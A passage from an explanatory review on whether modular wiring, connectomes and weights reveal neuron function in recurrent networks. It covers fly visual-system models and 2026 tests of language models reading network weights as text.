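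They did this by penalising mutual information, which is how much knowing one group's state reduces uncertainty about the other's. It is hard to calculate for many neurons at once, so they estimated it with a second network, T. This network receives the states of both groups, sometimes from the same moment and sometimes shuffled so that they come from different moments. It learns to give higher scores to the real pairs, and the estimate is

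Î = mean of T(real pairs) − ln(mean of e^T(shuffled pairs)).

If T can't tell the pairs apart and gives every pair the score c, the estimate is c − ln(eᶜ) = 0. Training alternates between the two networks. T learns to detect any dependence between the groups, while the recurrent network learns to do its task and remove that dependence. The researchers also penalised large weights.

In one task, plain tanh networks of 40 neurons had to remember two bits, each switched on or off by brief pulses. In the other, GRUs of 100 neurons received the sum of two chaotic signals, one from the Lorenz system and one from the Rössler system, and had to separate them. Both kinds of network performed well.

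The table gives Q for the two groups, averaged over 20 networks per task. The researchers calculated functional Q from the correlations between neurons' activations and structural Q from the sizes of the recurrent weights. The percentages express Q in more familiar terms, assuming the two groups have similar totals.

| | Two-bit memory | Signal separation |
|---|---|---|
| Functional Q | 0.299 | 0.375 |
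| Correlation between groups, relative to within groups | About 24% | About 14% |
| Structural Q | 0.114 | 0.088 |
| Connection strength between groups, relative to within groups | About 60% | About 69% |

In the signal task, the groups' activity was largely separate even though connections between groups were more than two-thirds as strong as those within them. Without the penalty on mutual information, structural Q was about zero in the signal task and functional Q was about zero in the memory task.

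Functional separation also came before structural separation. In the memory task, it rose quickly within the first 300 of 1,000 training steps, while structural separation grew more slowly. The GRUs showed the same order. Tomoda and colleagues conclude that functional specialisation probably drives the reorganisation of the weights. But their penalty acts directly on activity, and the weights change only as much as is needed to reduce the penalty, so the training method would be expected to produce this order. The result therefore isn't good evidence about networks trained without such a penalty.

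The penalty on large weights seems to link functional and structural separation. When the researchers left it out of the signal task, functional Q stayed at 0.380 but structural Q fell to 0.013. Without the penalty, a useless connection doesn't increase the loss, so training is unlikely to remove it. The structural figures for the GRUs also cover only the weights that produce new content, not those that control the gates. This could hide important connections, because in the English LSTM the syntax neuron acted on the number neurons through their gates.

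Independent activity doesn't guarantee a useful division of labour either. Half of the 20 memory networks developed no clear structural modules. In the example that Tomoda and colleagues examined, one group performed almost all of the task, while the other had weak connections and mostly random activity. Random activity in one group carries no information about the other, so this solution also satisfies the penalty. In some of the signal networks, the groups did not cleanly separate the three Lorenz output signals from the three Rössler ones.

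### How far the results carry over

All these networks are small and their tasks are simple. Béna and Goodman argue that if a fixed idea of specialisation fails in such a simple case, it is unlikely to be enough for a complex one. They also say that a simple task may put too little pressure on a network to specialise. Their result refutes the general claim that modular wiring guarantees separate functions, but it doesn't establish how often modular wiring and separate functions occur together in larger networks.

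Structural modules and specialised functions do sometimes occur together when training shapes the wiring. Zhang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks*, gave each of a GRU's 131 neurons a position on a circle and penalised strong connections over long distances. The network could have fewer than 10% of the possible connections, and training could replace one with another. When it learned to recognise human activities such as walking and lying down, four structural modules formed. Removing a module harmed recognition of some activities much more than others. These modules developed as the network learned the task, whereas Béna and Goodman fixed the boundary before training began. Removing modules also tests function more directly than probing, because it measures the effect on the network's own performance.

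Sparsity has a similar effect in some non-recurrent networks. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained networks with a penalty that favours few active parts and found compact groups that each served particular tasks. Keeping only one group preserved performance on its tasks and impaired performance on the others. This fits Béna and Goodman's finding that scarce resources encourage specialisation, although the multitask networks described earlier shared motifs even when they had more neurons than they needed.

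Studying fixed groups of neurons can also miss functions that a different division would reveal. Saha and colleagues divided the hidden state of tanh networks into two parts and scored the extent to which removing each part harmed only its own task. Dividing the neurons by their activity gave a score of 0.00, and searching for a better division of neurons raised it only to 0.08. Dividing the state into perpendicular directions gave 0.37, and allowing non-perpendicular directions gave 0.47. Similarly, two modules that each contain information about both digits might keep the digits in separate directions that combine neurons from both modules.

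Scores for whole groups are also a poor guide to single neurons. Suppose 20 of a module's 25 neurons respond only to its own digit and the other five respond only to the other digit. A classifier could read both digits from the module, so the module would look unspecialised even though every neuron is selective for one digit. Conversely, a module that represents only one digit may spread it so evenly over all 25 neurons that none has a distinct role. In the English LSTM, two of the 650 neurons in the second layer carried grammatical number across an intervening noun, and a score for the whole layer would not have revealed them.

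## Whether weights alone reveal what a neuron does

Q reduces thousands of connections to one number, so it is bound to miss much of what a group of neurons does. The full set of weights contains far more. Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, points out that weights and architecture together fully specify a network's behaviour, and asks why researchers don't simply learn a function that turns weights into interpretations. Part of the answer is that "the weights reveal what a neuron does" can mean three different things:

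- The weights and the activation function determine everything the network will do.
- A person or a program can deduce a neuron's role from the weights without running the network.
- A look at the pattern of connections is enough to see a neuron's role.

It is easy to slip from one of these to another, but they need different premises and face different objections.

### Knowing the weights without knowing the inputs

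In any artificial network, the weights determine the behaviour, provided we also know the biases, the activation function, the starting state and how the inputs are encoded. The weights have to be exact, because small errors build up from step to step, as they did in the approximate formulas for the second-largest-number network. *Network reconstruction may not mean dynamics prediction* (2024) trains one recurrent network to reproduce another's activity. It says that the other network's future activity can be predicted, on the assumption that the weights are recovered exactly.

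The best objection is that weights determine how a neuron responds to every possible input, but its role also depends on the input distribution, meaning which inputs occur and how often. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), where each input is 0 or 1. If the inputs vary independently, the neuron is active only when both are 1, so it detects a coincidence. With the same weights, the neuron just copies x₁ if x₂ is always 1, and it is never active if x₂ is always 0. Similarly, two of the neurons derived in the second-largest-number network would always end at the same value if every list began with its largest number.

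In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, 1,461 problems that involved reading, repairing or rewriting small networks, some of them recurrent. The model could write its own analysis programs and run a network up to 50 times per problem, but it couldn't train anything.

| What determines the right answer | Problems solved |
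|---|---|
| The weights alone | 448 of 448 (100%) |
| The weights and a statistical model stated in the problem | 256 of 271 (94%) |
| The network's behaviour on real data that the model didn't receive | 514 of 742 (69%) |

Learned weights may explain some of the difference, because nearly all the networks in the last row had learned their weights from data, while the researchers had written most of the others with a program. But they don't explain all of it. Among the problems with learned weights, the model failed on 6% when the answer didn't depend on unseen data and on 31% when it did.

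In one problem, GPT-6 Astra did much better after learning a single fact about the inputs. It was given ten networks, none of them recurrent, that classified photographs of 20 cat and dog breeds, and had to rewrite each network's final layer so that each pair of similar breeds became one class. It averaged the two breeds' weights, or came close to averaging them, and failed on all ten networks. When the researchers told it that the features entering this layer are never negative, it instead used the larger of the two weights for each feature and succeeded on eight of the ten.

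Some networks store information about their inputs. In another problem, the model inferred how the colours of neighbouring pixels were correlated from variances recorded in a normalisation layer. A plain recurrent network has no such layer, so information about its input distribution has to come from another source.

### What a wiring diagram leaves open

The claim that the pattern of connections is enough requires stronger assumptions. The important connections must be visible in the pattern, the neurons' own properties must make little difference, and a neuron's role must depend mainly on its neighbours. The structural modules that failed to specialise are already a reason to doubt the claim. Brains provide a better test, because neuroscientists can map all the connections in a piece of brain tissue (its connectome) but can't measure every neuron's other properties.

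A single neuron shows why those properties matter. Suppose it has a recurrent weight of 0.5, and its activation follows

h(t+1) = ReLU(g(0.5 h(t) + x(t)) + b),

where g is its gain and b its bias. If g is 1 and b is 0, the neuron loses half its content at every step. If g is 2, it keeps all of it. If b is very negative, the neuron is never active. All three neurons look the same in a wiring diagram. Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, describe this as a general problem: realistic models of spiking networks remain underconstrained even when they include the best available data on connections.

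Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied the problem with pairs of recurrent networks. The teacher network stands for a brain with a known connectome. The student network has the same connections but starts with different gains, biases and other single-neuron parameters. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar trained the student to match the activity of a sample of the teacher's neurons, then checked how well it predicted the rest. Two of the teachers used real connectomes, one from the circuit that controls movement in fruit fly larvae and the other from the system that tracks heading in adult flies.

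With recordings from only a few neurons, the student predicted the activity of the others well above chance, but its predictions failed without the connectome. The number of recordings it needed depended on the dimensionality of the teacher's activity, not on how many neurons the teacher had. If all the activity follows two underlying variables, for example, recordings from a few neurons can reveal both, whether the network has a hundred neurons or ten thousand. The known connections then help to show how the other neurons follow those variables.

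The connections are therefore informative but incomplete, and a small amount of recorded activity can supply most of the missing information. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* summarises the theory that a fixed wiring diagram often allows many different patterns of activity, and that recordings from a small subset of neurons can show which one occurs. Predictions well above chance are still not exact, so even a connectome with a few recordings doesn't give us everything that an artificial network's weights would.

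### What a task added to the fly's wiring

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, filled the gap with knowledge of what the circuit is for. They built a recurrent network of 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections from the wiring of the fruit fly's motion pathways. Neurons within each of the 64 types shared parameters, and the number of synapses between two neurons set the relative strength of their connection. This left only 734 unknown numbers: the neurons' time constants and resting potentials, and the strength of a single synapse for each kind of connection.

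The researchers trained 50 such networks to detect motion in videos, without using any recordings from flies. They then compared the ten best networks with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Together, the networks correctly predicted whether a neuron responds more strongly to increases or decreases in light for all 32 cell types where the answer is known. They also predicted that the cell types T4 and T5 respond to motion in particular directions, while the neurons that feed into them do not.

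To find out what the task contributed, Lappalainen and colleagues kept the wiring but gave the 734 numbers random values. These networks still accurately predicted the preference for light or dark, but they poorly predicted which neurons detect motion and which direction each prefers. This is plausible because detecting motion means comparing light at different times. That depends on how quickly neurons respond, which the wiring doesn't reveal. The wiring mattered too, since networks trained on motion predicted activity poorly when they were given only the connections between cell types, not those between individual neurons.

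Even wiring and task together didn't always determine what a neuron does. The 50 networks fell into three groups. The cell type T4c preferred upward motion in the first, as in real flies, preferred downward motion in the second, and had no preference in the third. Their average errors on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the upward group did best, but its error was less than half a percent below the downward group's. These two groups also disagreed about two cell types that inhibit T4c. Recording from T4c alone would identify the right group and so correct the predictions for those two types as well, which fits Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's finding that a few recordings can greatly improve predictions.

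The same models give evidence against judging a neuron by its visible connections. To detect the direction of motion, a neuron needs inputs from several places in the visual field, arranged asymmetrically. Nineteen cell types have such inputs, but the models predicted that only 12 of them respond selectively to motion. The distance between a neuron's inputs was also a poor guide to how selective it was. Although these are predictions rather than recordings, they show that the same local pattern can have different effects in different parts of one circuit.

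Knowing which neurons connect reveals more about what each one does when connections are sparse. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this in simulated networks that classified handwritten digits, giving a second network only the list of connections and the task. When 10% of the possible connections existed, the responses of the second network's neurons had a median correlation of 0.85 with those of the original. When 80% existed, the correlation was 0.38. When the second network was also given estimates of the connections' strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. In most trained recurrent networks every neuron connects to every other, so the list of connections is uninformative and only their strengths can help predict what a neuron does.

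### Why complete weights are still hard to read

An artificial network has no such gap. Its gains, biases and connection strengths are all stored in a file, and the weights already reflect whatever the task contributed during training. A researcher needs neither recordings nor the task to predict a neuron's activity. But deducing what a neuron does from these values can take too many steps for a person to carry out. The Alignment Research Center had all 432 parameters of its network and knew the input distribution, but derived the functions of only five neurons.

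Deduction can work extremely well when a network has a simple design. One of Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani's problems uses a recurrent ReLU network of 23 neurons that runs without any input. Each of its four outputs repeats after a fixed number of steps, and the problem is to find that number exactly. Simulation doesn't help because runs are limited to 1,024 steps, while the cycle can be longer than 10¹³ steps.

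GPT-6 Astra first rescaled the neurons until all the weights were whole numbers, which doesn't change what a ReLU network does. Pairs of neurons then turned out to be counters that count up to some number and start again. Other neurons become active when several counters reach particular values at the same step. If one counter reaches its value every 4 steps and another every 6, for example, they coincide every 12 steps when their starting points differ by an even number, and never when they differ by an odd one. In one of the networks, two counters with periods of 152 and 428 coincided every 16,264 steps. Each coincidence advanced a chain of four more counters, which made the last output repeat after

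16,264 × 488 × 234 × 66 × 220 = 26,966,815,349,760 steps.

The model solved all 20 of these problems without running a network. In this case the weights revealed both what the neurons do and something about their behaviour that nobody could have learned by watching them.

A related problem used GRUs, and there the deduction led away from single neurons. The task was to merge two GRUs of 64 neurons each into a smaller one. GPT-6 Astra saw from the weights that about 48 neurons in each had almost constant gates and such weak signals that they behaved almost linearly. Together, these 96 neurons approximately follow

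x(t+1) = F x(t) + G u(t) + d,

where x holds their activations and u the inputs. If x starts at zero, it can only ever be a combination of the columns of L, FL, F²L and so on, where L consists of G and d side by side. In the pair of networks that the researchers examined, those columns span only 15 or 16 dimensions. The 96 neurons therefore share at most 16 variables, and a separate description of each neuron would mostly repeat the same information. The model computed the shared variables once in the merged network, and all 70 problems of this kind succeeded.

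The main objection to these results is that people designed the structures that the model found. The counters followed a plan, and the researchers had built the nearly linear neurons to carry the same signals in both GRUs. Training doesn't guarantee that a network has a short description. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in networks that play the video game Breakout. GPT-6 Astra wrote the weights of one network and left all but 4% of them at zero, whereas a network trained on the game uses nearly all of its weights. Two language models translated the written network's weights into Python without running it, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. Two of its neurons tracked which way the ball was moving, and four predicted where it would land. The paper tests this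 kind of translation only on networks that language models had written.

However, failures on trained networks don't prove that the information can't be recovered from the weights. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani gave GPT-6.2 Astra 30 of the problems on which its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had done worst. The newer model solved 29, and the older one had solved 13. On the 15 problems that depended on unseen photographs, the score rose from 1 to 14. Selecting the older model's worst results exaggerates the improvement somewhat, but much of the earlier difficulty clearly lay in the analysis and not in the weights.

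### Language models that read weights as text

The problems above allowed the use of programs and a limited number of runs. A stricter test is to print a network's weights as text and ask a language model, without any tools, what the network does. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2 November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can do this. In one example, it read 17,253 weights and named the game, Breakout, with 99% confidence.

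Goworek and colleagues reproduced the result. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in 12 of 12 attempts, and fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. But most of the evidence was in the first layer. If nothing ever appears at some square of the board, training never changes the weights from that square, and they stay small. The first layer therefore records where objects appeared, and a person can see this in a simple heatmap. The weights thus contain some information about the training inputs, but only about their layout. With a network trained on Whac-A-Mole, GPT-6 Astra found all nine holes and named the game in all three attempts, but it incorrectly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them, and it did not identify which action hits them.

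In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on convolutional image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters, none of them recurrent. In most attempts, Ahmed asked which image dataset the network had learned from, but for the satellite photographs he asked what the images showed.

| What the network had learned from | Claude Opus 5.5's answer | Its confidence (%) |
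|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (vehicles and animals), two networks | CIFAR-10 both times | 90 and 92 |
| Japanese characters, two networks | MNIST (handwritten digits) both times | 80 and 85 |
| Cats and dogs, two networks | Right once, wrong once | 35 and 30 |
| Fast food, three networks | CIFAR-10 every time | 45 to 60 |
| Satellite photographs, one network | Animal photographs | 70 |
| CIFAR-10 with the outputs reordered | CIFAR-10, with the wrong classes | 72 |
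| CIFAR-10 with the weights shuffled | CIFAR-10 as a best guess | 45 |

The reordered network is the most informative case. In CIFAR-10's standard order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles, but Ahmed moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. The model correctly grouped these four outputs from the weights, but it named them from memory according to the standard order. It therefore mistook cars and trucks for deer and horses, and all its interpretations of pairs of classes were wrong.

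This is partly a problem with the question. The weights don't record that output 4 stands for a car, so a reader has to infer it from what the network responds to, which takes a long calculation through every layer. Claude Opus 5.5 was good at shorter calculations, such as correctly working out that one network had stopped training after about three updates. But by its own account, it read the first and last layers closely and only sampled the middle ones. Ahmed ran most of the tests only once, so the kind of mistake the answers share matters more than any individual answer.

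*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) reports mixed results with the same model. The model correctly named the game in 14 of 20 attempts with networks that play Atari games from the console's memory, whose bytes have no spatial layout to recognise. It also recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained. With networks for simpler control problems, however, it named whichever well-known problem had the right number of inputs and outputs in 47 of 56 attempts.

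Some wrong answers come from failing to read the weights rather than from misunderstanding the question. In *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (2026), a small language model had to say which of six shapes a network represented. It got 58 of 60 right when the prompt contained the shape's name, but only 11 of 60 from the weights, about what guessing would give.

Network size also limits what weights alone can reveal. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) reports that language models without tools could read small networks that make clinical predictions, but not larger ones. According to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was reliable in those tests on networks with 353 weights but less reliable at 3,457. With a calculation tool, the models handled networks of up to 38,401 weights, but they did equally well when they couldn't see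 the weights. Their success came from experimenting on the networks, so it is not evidence that anyone can deduce a network's function without running it.

*Weight Oracles* (2026) trained a language model to predict a small transformer's output from the transformer's weights. This worked only when the researchers broke the calculation into explicit steps. The model could use individual weights but couldn't combine enough operations at once, which suggests why it is hard to tell what a neuron does from weights alone. A recurrent network makes this harder because its weights act again at every time step. For example, the weights show which neurons excite and inhibit one another, but it took activity and interventions to show that the kick neurons start a switch.
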